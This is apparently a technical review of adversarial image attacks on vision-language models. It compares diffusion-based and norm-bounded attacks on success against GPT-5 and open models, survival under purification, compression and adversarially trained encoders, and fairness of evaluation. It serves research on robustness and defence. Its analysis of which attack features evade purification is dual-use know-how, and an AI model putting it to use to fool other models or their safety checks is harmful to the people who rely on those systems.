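Diffusion-generated adversarial images survive purification better than norm-bounded ones do, but purification still stops most attacks of both kinds. Their advantage is much smaller against JPEG compression and smoothing, and it may not come from diffusion.

### Four ways to defend a VLM

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and nearby pixels. Both discard fine detail, including any that an attacker added.

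*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the standard method for filtering adversarial changes out of an image with a diffusion model. It adds noise to the image up to a diffusion timestep $t^*$, denoises it and passes the result to the victim model, which needs no retraining. Nie and colleagues reasoned that adversarial changes are small local structures, which noise should remove before it erases the subject. They also proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as noise increases. But too much noise erases the subject too, so $t^*$ has to be a compromise, and they used 0.15 on ImageNet.

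Adversarial training changes the victim's encoder instead of the picture. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, compare several defences, including FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ without any labels. FARE searches for the small change $\delta$ that moves a picture's features furthest from those of the original encoder, then trains the new encoder to undo the damage:

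$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The two common versions use $\epsilon=2/255$ and $\epsilon=4/255$.

### Why a change that carries meaning might last longer

At $t^*=0.15$, the picture has a weight of about 0.89 and the noise 0.46. Relative to the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of about 66 brightness levels. That is four times the largest change a bound of 16/255 allows, so the noise hides a single altered pixel.

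A change spread over many pixels can still survive the defence. Averaged over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, the noise is about 4 levels, so a uniform shift of 16 levels remains detectable. The denoising network then tends to keep a faint outline as part of the picture and remove pixel-to-pixel flicker as noise.

AdvDiffVLM's ten passes may strengthen this effect, because any target content that lasts from one pass to the next has already survived something like purification.

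Nie and colleagues' tests on small pictures fit this explanation. A classifier protected by DiffPure was correct on 70% of pictures under a norm-bounded attack but only 55% under StAdv, which moves pixels instead of adding a pattern. The best depth was also greater for StAdv. The two attacks may differ in strength, so the comparison is only suggestive. Nie and colleagues also warn that DiffPure cannot defend against colour changes.

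Mathematical guarantees don't help much here. Fu and colleagues prove that noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ restores a classifier's original label if

$$\sigma>\frac{2\,\|\epsilon_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)} ,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial change, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the right label and its closest rival on noisy clean pictures. Take $p_1=0.99$ and $p_2=0.01$, which is generous. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, DiffPure's noise has $\sigma\approx 0.26$, so the guarantee covers changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 0.6. Altering every value of a 224 by 224 picture by a single brightness level already has a length of 1.5, and altering every value by 16 levels has a length of 24. Whether purification stops these attacks is therefore a question for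 experiments.

### Purification stops most attacks of both kinds

Guo and colleagues used DiffPure at a depth of 0.15 to purify the images from their main comparison, then counted the successful attacks again. SIA-CWA was the strongest norm-bounded attack in that comparison before purification.

| Victim | SIA-CWA, before | SIA-CWA, after | AdvDiffVLM, before | AdvDiffVLM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
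| BLIP-2 | 51.8% | 2.6% | 66.7% | 10.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.8% | 2.2% | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.5% | 4.0% | 91.2% | 18.0% |
| Img2LLM | 40.6% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 10.5% |

After purification, AdvDiffVLM kept 15% to 24% of its successes, while SIA-CWA kept about 5% or less. With 1,000 images per attack, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. On LLaVA-1.5, the two attacks succeeded about equally often without a defence, but AdvDiffVLM succeeded more than four times as often as SIA-CWA after purification.

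Guo and colleagues emphasise that their attack, AdvDiffVLM, beats DiffPure more than 10% of the time. In the same results, DiffPure stopped at least three-quarters of AdvDiffVLM's otherwise successful attacks on every victim model in the table.

Using a diffusion model did not by itself make the images survive defences better. AdvDiffuser reached 3.2% on BLIP-2 after purification, about the same as SIA-CWA, though it had reached only 10.4% before purification.

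The images that survive purification may also be the ones in which people can see the target. Purification keeps whatever resembles ordinary picture content, so it should preserve a visible skateboard more often than a hidden pattern. Having people label the purified images would show how many of the remaining successes actually fool the model.

### PSI against FOA on GPT-5

Yao and colleagues tested three defences with GPT-5 as the victim and concluded that PSI loses less than FOA under all three, but their results support this for only one of them.

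| Defence | FOA | PSI | PSI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 78.6% | 2.8 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.7% | 61.1% | 2.4 |
| JPEG compression | 61.9% | 64.9% | 3.0 |
| DiffPure | 19.7% | 34.2% | 14.5 |

Smoothing lowered PSI's success rate by 17.5 points and FOA's by 17.1. JPEG compression lowered them by 13.7 and 13.9 points. The two methods' drops differ by much less than the sampling error, so PSI's lead under both filters is just the small lead it had without them. DiffPure lowered PSI's success rate by 44.4 points and FOA's by 56.1, which is a real advantage for PSI. But DiffPure still stopped more than half of PSI's successful attacks.

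S-ASR, the rate at which attacks succeed without GPT-5 remarking on tampering, fell less than the ordinary success rate. Smoothing lowered S-ASR by 6.2 points for PSI and 8.3 for FOA. The share of successes that drew no such remark therefore rose from 80% to 93% for PSI and from 75% to 82% for FOA. A mild filter blocks some attacks but also seems to remove the traces that would have made GPT-5 suspicious of the others.

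Guo and colleagues found a much larger advantage under JPEG compression. They measured how similar the victim model's answer was to the target sentence. On BLIP-2, compression erased about 54% of the similarity that SIA-CWA had gained over unaltered pictures, but only 14% of AdvDiffVLM's gain.

The results probably disagree because the comparisons used different attacks. SIA-CWA matches whole images, and its changes look almost like static, whereas FOA builds on M-Attack, whose changes show recognisable pieces of the target when amplified. If that is the reason, resistance to compression depends on whether the change contains picture-like shapes, which a norm-bounded attack can also produce.

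### AGD's unusually high survival rates

Xia and colleagues tested AGD against five defences. Besides JPEG compression and DiffPure, they used R&P, which resizes the picture and pads its borders at random, and two further purifiers, SOAP and MimicDiffusion. These are the success rates on BLIP-2:

| Defence | AttackVLM | AdvDiffVLM | AGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 66.2% | 89.4% |
| JPEG compression | 25.6% | 45.8% | 87.6% |
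| R&P | 26.5% | 44.0% | 60.8% |
| SOAP | 68.0% | 53.1% | 88.5% |
| DiffPure | 26.1% | 45.8% | 82.3% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 39.4% | 51.2% |

Of the five defences, JPEG compression is the closest to the low-pass filter in AGD's frequency argument, and it lowered AGD's success rate by less than 2 points. R&P lowered it by almost 29 points, although R&P is not designed to remove particular frequencies. AGD's signal may therefore depend on the exact position or scale of the picture. AGD's advantage was also much smaller on LLaVA-1.5, where AGD succeeded on 31.4% of pictures after DiffPure and AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 30.4%.

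Xia and colleagues' DiffPure results are hard to reconcile with those of Guo and colleagues. Both papers report a success rate of about 66% for AdvDiffVLM on BLIP-2 without a defence, but after DiffPure, Guo and colleagues report 10.2% and Xia and colleagues report 45.8%. It is also surprising that AGD survives DiffPure, because it adds its signal in the last five steps, when the noise weight is at most about 0.17. A purifier that adds noise with a weight of 0.46 should mask much of that signal. A milder purifier in Xia and colleagues' tests would explain both results.

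Their success rule may also be lenient. Under four of the five defences, AttackVLM's success rate on BLIP-2 was between 24.8% and 26.5%. Without any defence, ACA and Chain-of-Attack did poorly, scoring 25.9% and 22.6%. These rates would probably not be so close unless roughly a quarter of BLIP-2's answers counted as successes even when the attack had no effect. The pattern on LLaVA-1.5 is similar, at around 16% to 17%. Running the same test on the unaltered pictures would settle the question. In Guo and colleagues' test, unaltered pictures scored 0%.

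### Adversarially trained encoders

Yao and colleagues tested attacks on an adversarially trained BLIP-2 model that used the 4/255 version of FARE. PSI succeeded on 64.3% of pictures, FOA on 54.4%, M-Attack on 53.2%, AdvDiffVLM on 14.2%, and AttackVLM, which matches whole images, on 0.3%.

One suggested explanation is that PSI does well because its changes differ from the pixel-level ones the encoder was trained on. AdvDiffVLM's result doesn't fit this. Its changes are also unrestricted, yet its rate was about half its rate on MiniGPT-4, while M-Attack and FOA kept about two-thirds of theirs. Crop matching, which M-Attack and FOA use and PSI uses in modified form, seems to matter more.

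The norm-bounded attacks were also allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit used to train the encoder, so FARE was not built for them either. The comparison doesn't include the same BLIP-2 model with its ordinary encoder, so it doesn't show how much protection FARE added.

### What the defences do to ordinary pictures

Every defence also processes unattacked images. Fu and colleagues measured how much this reduces LLaVA-1.5's performance, using 500 images for each task. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions (higher is better). VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA questions are about text in them.

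| Defence | Captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5% | 37.1% |
| Trainable JPEG layer | 113.3 | 68.8% | 34.6% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 71.7% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 68.3% | 27.6% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 67.3% | 20.9% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 70.3% | 28.3% |

DiffPure lowered the caption score by about 8% but reduced LLaVA-1.5's correct answers about text by almost half. The diffusion model redraws small letters because they are local structure, just like an adversarial pattern.

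As a rough estimate, purifying every picture would reduce the total number of wrong answers only if more than about 14% of pictures were adversarial. This assumes that purification loses 7 correct answers per 100 ordinary pictures, as on VQAv2, and prevents 44 false ones per 100 attacked pictures, as with PSI on GPT-5. The two figures come from different models. A false answer chosen by an attacker may also do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, so a service handling sensitive pictures might choose to purify every picture even if far fewer were adversarial.

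DiffCAP, Fu and colleagues' own method, is meant to save time by adding only as much noise as each picture needs. It adds noise in small steps until the encoder's features barely change from one step to the next, then denoises the picture. This took 1.1 seconds per picture, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Against AttackVLM on MiniGPT-4, DiffCAP cut the similarity between answer and target from 0.730 to 0.465, close to the 0.419 for unaltered pictures. It might work less well on a picture with natural-looking target content, because the picture's features could settle before the noise has removed that content. Testing DiffCAP on pictures from PSI or AdvDiffVLM would show whether this happens.

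In this section's comparisons of AdvDiffVLM, AGD and PSI, none of the attacks on VLMs were designed to overcome the defence, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. When *ADBM* (2024) re-evaluated DiffPure on a classifier with a stronger attack that took the purifier into account, the reported accuracy under attack fell from 71.29% to 45.83%. *PureProof* (2026) reports a targeted attack on VLMs that consistently outperforms earlier ones against purification.

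## Is the comparison with norm-bounded attacks fair?

In most comparisons so far, the norm-bounded attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels, while AdvDiffVLM, AGD and PSI had no such limit. Larger changes usually transfer better, so a diffusion-based attack might do better just because it changes the image more. The usual reply is that a pixel limit is a poor measure of what people notice, so it is the wrong thing to hold equal.

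### Larger changes transfer better

Yuan and colleagues ran their norm-bounded attack on 100 image pairs at four bounds and averaged its success over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Bound | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

Doubling the bound from 16 to 32 added 20 points, more than the largest lead over the best norm-bounded attack that either AdvDiffVLM or PSI reported in its own paper. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on classifiers, found that success rose with the bound for every transfer attack it tested. As the bound grew, features of the target class, "bubble", also became more obvious in the perturbations.

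We don't know how much AdvDiffVLM and PSI change the pixels. Guo and colleagues report SSIM, LPIPS, FID and BRISQUE, and Yao and colleagues report LPIPS and BRISQUE, but neither paper gives the largest or average pixel change in the finished pictures. This omission is common. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* rates attacks on success, transfer, number of queries, fluency of any text, and resistance to defences, but not on how much the picture changed.

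For classifiers, *AdvAD* (2025) ran several attacks directly against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures and reports the largest change to any value and the Euclidean length of the whole change. Dividing that length by the square root of the 150,528 values in a picture gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a kind of average change per value.

| Attack | Type | Largest change (levels) | RMSE (levels) |
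|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, the standard iterative attack, at 8/255 | Norm-bounded | 8 | 5.4 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion | 63 | 7.5 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 189 | 20.1 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 214 | 34.5 |

An attack that can change each pixel value by at most 16 cannot have an RMSE above 16, and DiffAttack and ACA both exceed that. *AdvAD* treats transfer as comparable only between attacks with similar budgets, so it leaves the unrestricted attacks out of its transfer tests.

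### One bound, different strengths

Even attacks that share a bound may not be equally strong. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, compared seven attacks on classifiers, all limited to changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. They ran each attack until it had fooled the surrogate to the same degree, then tested the images on nine other classifiers.

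PGD's images had an RMSE of about 7. Two variants that add momentum, so that each step also follows earlier gradients, reached about 12. PGD's RMSE is lower because the gradient is large at a few pixels and tiny at most of them, so PGD leaves many pixels well inside the limit. An attack that changed 19% of the values by the full 16 levels and left the rest alone would also have an RMSE of 7, yet its infinity norm would be the same as that of an attack that changed every value by 16.

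Attacks with a larger RMSE generally transferred better. To check whether this was more than a correlation, Chen and colleagues added an RMSE term to each attack's loss and stopped at the same surrogate loss as before. Both RMSE and transfer rose for every attack and every surrogate. They then tuned all the attacks to an RMSE of 15, and nearly all the differences in transfer disappeared. They conclude that some attacks have a reputation for better transfer partly because their changes to the image are 70% to 130% larger in Euclidean length.

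Norm-bounded attacks aren't uniform either. In the PSI tests, AnyAttack's LPIPS distance from the source was more than twice M-Attack's under the same bound of 16/255. The result at equal RMSE has limited scope, though, because the seven attacks all used the same loss and differed mainly in how they turned gradients into steps. Attacks on VLMs also differ in what they match (whole pictures, crops or patches), and this turns out to matter far more than how they compute steps.

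### What a pixel limit leaves out

The largest pixel change is an especially bad measure of how visible a diffusion model's edits are. If the model redraws a black railing against a white sky and the edge lands one pixel to the left, some values change by almost 255 levels, and nobody notices. A figure like ACA's 214 levels could therefore come from either an invisible change or a ruined picture.

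RMSE is better but still unreliable. DiffAttack's RMSE is well below ACA's, yet in the human study of Fazlija and colleagues, people rated DiffAttack's pictures as more obviously altered than ACA's, relative to real photographs. (The attacks had a tougher classifier to fool in that study, so the pictures are not the same ones.)

Staying within a norm bound also doesn't guarantee that people miss the change. *Hide and Seek* (2022) implemented 20 attacks, including some that plant hidden triggers in a model, and asked people to pick out the suspicious images. Based on more than 1,500 responses, it concludes that most of the published attacks are not really stealthy. Visibility depended on the kind of change and on the image's size, quality and content.

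If visibility depends on the picture, using one bound for all pictures is wasteful. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) proposes a scheme that raises the budget for each picture in stages and stops as soon as the picture fools a validation model that the attack itself doesn't use. GA-DMI-FSA, the transfer attack in the SCOOTER study, comes from this paper. At the same average reward for small changes, the scheme's success rate was up to 16 points higher than that of a fixed-budget attack.

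The result can change a lot depending on what we hold equal. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) generated images using one classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, DenseNet-121.

| Attack | Success | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded, 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.863 |
| Norm-bounded, 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.788 |
| Norm-bounded, 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.603 |
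| Latent optimisation, no bound | 100% | 0.781 |

The unrestricted attack leads by 57 points when the norm-bounded attack uses the usual bound of 16/255. It is fairer to compare them at a similar SSIM, which means a bound of 8/255, and the lead then grows to 85 points. This evidence is thin, because it covers only one pair of classifiers and the norm-bounded attack is identified only as the "traditional" method. SSIM also averages over the whole image, while the unrestricted changes are mostly on the main subject, where people look.

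The reply is therefore a good argument against the pixel limit, but some limit is still needed, because an attacker who can change a picture visibly can always paste in the target. Anyone who rejects the pixel limit because it doesn't measure visibility has to measure visibility another way, and the only common substitute for attacks on VLMs is LPIPS. By LPIPS, PSI's images (0.192) are slightly closer to their sources than those of M-Attack (0.209) or FOA (0.217), so there is no sign that PSI wins by changing the images more. AdvDiffVLM (0.214) scores about the same as M-Attack and FOA.

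### The limits hidden in the settings

"Unrestricted" attacks do have budgets, but the budgets are settings of the generation process. *AdvAD* offers a way to add them up. It runs the diffusion steps without a neural network, using the noise that it originally added to the photograph in place of the network's prediction. If the attack lowers that noise by $\delta_t$ at step $t$, the finished picture is exactly

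$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\sum_t\lambda_t\,\delta_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} .$$

AdvDiffVLM's guidance lowers the predicted noise by at most $s\,\delta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, where $s$ is the guidance strength and $\delta$ the clip. Putting this into the sum, and repeating it for $N$ passes that start at depth $t^*$, gives a rough ceiling on how far the guidance itself can move any value of the latent:

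$$B\approx N\,s\,\delta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}}-1\right)=10\times 35\times 0.0025\times 0.23\approx 0.2 .$$

Latent values are typically about 1 in magnitude. Doubling the strength, the clip or the number of passes doubles the ceiling, but doubling the depth from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies it by more than five on the noise schedule of Ho et al.

The same kind of estimate for the other two methods, adding up their largest possible pushes, gives very different ceilings.

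| Method | Settings | Rough ceiling on one latent value |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | Strength 35, clip 0.0025, depth 0.2, ten passes | 0.2 |
| AGD | Push of 6 on the predicted noise, last five steps | 1.5 |
| PSI | Strength 20, clip 0.0025, about 200 steps | 10 |

PSI's ceiling is about fifty times AdvDiffVLM's, but its images have a slightly lower LPIPS. The ceilings don't account for the network's response, which can erase or amplify a change. PSI also uses the source image's recorded noise to restore it at every step, whereas AdvDiffVLM redraws fine detail from fresh random noise, which changes the image even with zero guidance. These settings therefore can't replace measuring the finished image, and two papers that both call their attacks "unrestricted" may have allowed very different amounts of change.

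*AdvAD* proves that if the change to the noise stays below a fixed size at every step, every pixel stays within a chosen bound of the original image, 8/255 in its experiments. The proof works because the attack leaves out the diffusion model's neural network. The attack therefore also lacks the network's learned knowledge of what pictures look like, and that knowledge is the main reason for using a diffusion model.

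Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, try a compromise. They optimise the latent of Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, skip the denoising, and add a penalty for every pixel value that ends up more than 16 levels from the source:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max\big(|x_{\text{adv},i}-x_i|-\epsilon,\;0\big),\qquad\lambda=10 .$$

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack fooled nine classifiers (including the surrogate) 89.9% of the time on average, against 83.4% for the best norm-bounded attack. However, its penalty for exceeding the limit is weak. If every pixel value overshot the limit by another 16 levels, the penalty would be only about 0.6, while the classification loss that the attack raises can grow by several units. The 6.5-point lead is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the images exceeded the limit.

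Clipping the finished images to within 16/255 of their sources and testing them again would be a quick, useful check on all of these methods. The clipped images would look somewhat less natural, but the test would show how much of the methods' success depends on changes that the norm-bounded attacks were not allowed to make.

### What diffusion adds to PSI

PSI is the best place to separate the causes, because Yao and colleagues removed its parts one at a time.

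They name the image collection but not how many pictures they used. The collection has 1,000, according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), and rates such as 78.6% and 75.5% fit that number. The intervals below assume 1,000 pictures per variant and treat the variants as independent samples.

| Variant | Success on GPT-5 | Loss against full PSI (points) | 95% interval of the loss | BRISQUE |
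|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PSI | 78.6% | | | 22.14 |
| No diffusion, bound 16/255 | 75.5% | 3.1 | −0.6 to 6.8 | 51.49 |
| No diffusion, bound 12/255 | 65.5% | 13.1 | 9.2 to 17.0 | 42.45 |
| Random regions | 71.3% | 7.3 | 3.5 to 11.1 | 25.60 |
| One fixed whole-picture target | 22.8% | 55.8 | 52.2 to 59.4 | 22.28 |

Removing the diffusion model lowered the success rate by about 3 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero. All the variants probably started from the same image pairs, so counting the pairs on which only one variant worked would give a narrower interval and might show a small real effect. Removing the changing regions lowered the success rate by almost 56 points. The drop was about as large on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 75.8% to 18.9%, and on Grok-4, from 81.4% to 24.5%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which even the full attack rarely fooled, the rate fell from 21.8% to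 6.6%.

M-Attack and FOA had already shown that region matching works without diffusion, so PSI's success rate on GPT-5 is mostly not evidence for diffusion. Diffusion did produce cleaner images, with less than half the BRISQUE score, and raised the stealthy success rate from 57.0% to 62.8%, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors.

The run at 12/255 suggests how much success a norm-bounded attack would lose if its images had to be as clean as PSI's. Tightening the bound from 16/255 to 12/255 lowered BRISQUE by 9 points and success by 10. At that rate, the bound would have to fall to about 3/255 to match PSI's BRISQUE, and at least the attack of Yuan and colleagues hardly works there. This straight-line extrapolation is crude, and BRISQUE responds far more to static than to odd content. Still, if people notice static, diffusion gives PSI a large advantage at equal visibility, and the 3-point figure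 understates it. If they notice strange content, the comparison needs a score that measures it, such as LPIPS, which Yao and colleagues don't report for the variants without diffusion.

Diffusion seems to help more when the rest of the attack is weak. The next table compares the PSI variants with AttackVLM, which matches whole images under a norm bound.

| | Matches whole pictures | Matches regions |
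|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded, 16/255 | 3.0% | 75.5% |
| Diffusion | 22.8% | 78.6% |

Diffusion adds about 20 points in the left column and about 3 in the right. The 20 is only a rough figure, because AttackVLM isn't just PSI with two parts removed. Two stronger norm-bounded attacks that also match whole pictures reached 4.2% and 9.6%. Perhaps diffusion and region matching both keep the picture from overfitting to the surrogates, so the second adds little once the first is there.

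The ablation without diffusion was run only on GPT-5. PSI's clearest leads over FOA were on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the adversarially trained BLIP-2, and nobody has shown whether those leads come from diffusion or from better regions.

### AdvDiffVLM with a single surrogate

The closest thing to a matched comparison for AdvDiffVLM is the test with one CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, in which SIA scored slightly higher than AdvDiffVLM on BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The next table gives the scores for all four victim models, along with the scores of unaltered images from Guo and colleagues' main experiment. The scores again measure how similar the victim's answer was to the target sentence.

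| Victim | Unaltered pictures | SIA | AdvDiffVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser (contains the surrogate) | 0.477 | 0.747 | 0.698 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.493 | 0.533 | 0.528 |
| LLaVA | 0.519 | 0.592 | 0.579 |
| Img2LLM | 0.529 | 0.539 | 0.540 |

SIA does better than AdvDiffVLM on three of the four victim models, but the gaps on BLIP-2 and Img2LLM are no larger than the variation Guo and colleagues saw between repeated runs of their main experiment. I would say the two attacks transfer about equally well, with perhaps a small edge for SIA on LLaVA. AdvDiffVLM needs much less computing time, but it has no transfer advantage here that natural-looking changes could explain.

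With four encoders, AdvDiffVLM leads, but it also uses adaptive weights, which none of the norm-bounded attacks in that comparison used. In the one-pass ablation, adaptive weights raised its success on BLIP-2 by 16 points over equal weights. Its lead over the best norm-bounded attack on BLIP-2 is 14.9 points. The weighting might explain the whole lead, and running SIA with the same weights would show whether it does. FOA's success suggests that adaptive weights work for norm-bounded attacks too.

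### Does a natural look cause transfer?

Yao and colleagues argue that naturalness helps an attack succeed, and their best support is that success against GPT-5 rises with their naturalness score (14.7%, 36.2% and 52.3% in the low, medium and high groups). The score comes from a classifier they attached to the surrogate models, and they pooled the images from all the earlier attacks.

Pooling the attacks can create such a trend even when naturalness has no effect on either attack's success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak attack succeeds on 10% of its 1,000 pictures and a strong one on 70% of its 1,000, regardless of naturalness. If 800 of the weak attack's pictures fall in the low-naturalness group and 800 of the strong attack's fall in the high-naturalness group, the success rate is 22% in the low group and 58% in the high one. Reporting the trend separately for each attack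 would remove this problem.

The score is also a problem because it comes from the surrogates. A picture that matches the target strongly on the surrogates will tend to make the attached classifier confident, whether or not the picture is natural. The three groups may therefore reflect how well the attack worked on the surrogates, which would explain the trend even if naturalness had no effect.

Other results in the same paper suggest the opposite, at least if "natural" means free of visible noise. AdvDiffVLM had a BRISQUE of 22.59 and succeeded on 13.1% of pictures against GPT-5, while M-Attack had 47.68 and succeeded on 73.8%. Results for attacks on classifiers are similar. Shaar and colleagues compared eight attacks and found that DiffAttack had the lowest average success for two of the three surrogates. Yet *AdvAD* reports that DiffAttack's pictures scored better than PGD's on MUSIQ,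 which, like BRISQUE, measures quality without a source image.

Yao and colleagues sometimes use the word for changes that contain recognisable pieces of the target, such as the horse-like outline in AnyAttack's noisy picture. This version of the claim is more plausible and fits the *BlackboxBench* observation that target features become more obvious as the bound and the success rate rise. But it worsens the fairness problem, because people may see those pieces too.

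The ablation is stronger evidence than the trend because it changes only one part of the method. Its estimate of the diffusion model's effect on transfer to GPT-5 ranges from 0 to 7 points.

### A test that would be fair

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing different kinds of attacks can mislead because the methods are not mutually exclusive, and they recommend asking how well the methods combine. That advice applies here because diffusion and region matching are separate components of an attack. The useful experiment would keep region matching and compare results with and without diffusion.

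Every version should use the same loss and the same surrogates, but published comparisons often don't. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, ran its own method on three CLIP encoders, one much larger than the others. It ran rivals that combine several surrogates, such as AdvDiffVLM, on the models specified in their own papers. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of the better surrogates from that of the better method.

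Computing time needs matching as well. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, average success rose from 29.0% after 50 iterations to 60.0% after 300, and then only to 62.3% after 500. A comparison at 50 iterations would have put a slow-starting attack at a disadvantage. The simplest rule is to run each version until its success stops rising on a model that is neither a surrogate nor a victim, and to report the time it took. Researchers can use the same held-out model to choose the other settings, which avoids tuning on the victims.

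The pictures should go through an ordinary 8-bit file format before any victim model receives them, as Wang and colleagues also recommend. Commercial services require this, but studies on open models sometimes feed in unrounded numbers. The difference matters because rounding erases any change smaller than half a brightness level, and the largest changes made by an extreme version of *AdvAD* ranged from about half a level to just over one level, depending on the classifier.

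The test should run each attack at several strengths rather than one, for example bounds of 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the norm-bounded attack and four guidance strengths for the diffusion attack. People should then rate the pictures on the SCOOTER scale beside real photographs, so that each attack's success rate can be plotted as a curve against the gap in ratings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the norm-bounded attack succeeds on 60% of pictures at a gap of 1.0 and 80% at a gap of 1.8, while the diffusion attack succeeds on 70% at a gap of 1.4. The diffusion attack seems 10 points better if it is compared only with the 60% result, but the norm-bounded curve would also reach about 70% at a gap of 1.4, so the two attacks do about equally well at the same gap.

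Liu and colleagues instead suggest a single score, the success rate multiplied by an average reward for small changes. This is convenient for a contest, but the ranking then depends on how the reward is defined. An attack with 80% success and an average reward of 0.5 scores 0.40, below one with 50% success and a reward of 0.9, which scores 0.45. A reward that falls off more slowly with the size of the change could reverse the order. A curve lets readers decide how to weigh success against the size of the change.

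The same success rule has to apply to every attack, with the same judge, question to the victim model and similarity threshold. The judge should also score the model's answers to unaltered images, to show how often the rule counts a success by chance. Images in which people also report seeing the target should not count as successes.

Detecting a real 3-point difference with 80% probability at success rates near 77% takes about 2,900 pictures per version, or fewer if the analysis pairs the results picture by picture. The ratings are less of an obstacle. At SCOOTER's cost of about £215 per attack, eight conditions would cost roughly £1,700, and two more for untouched and merely regenerated photographs would add £430. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest using their 30,000 existing ratings to build an automatic score that matches human judgements more closely. It could help choose the strengths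 in advance, but would need checking on attacks against VLMs, which those ratings don't cover.
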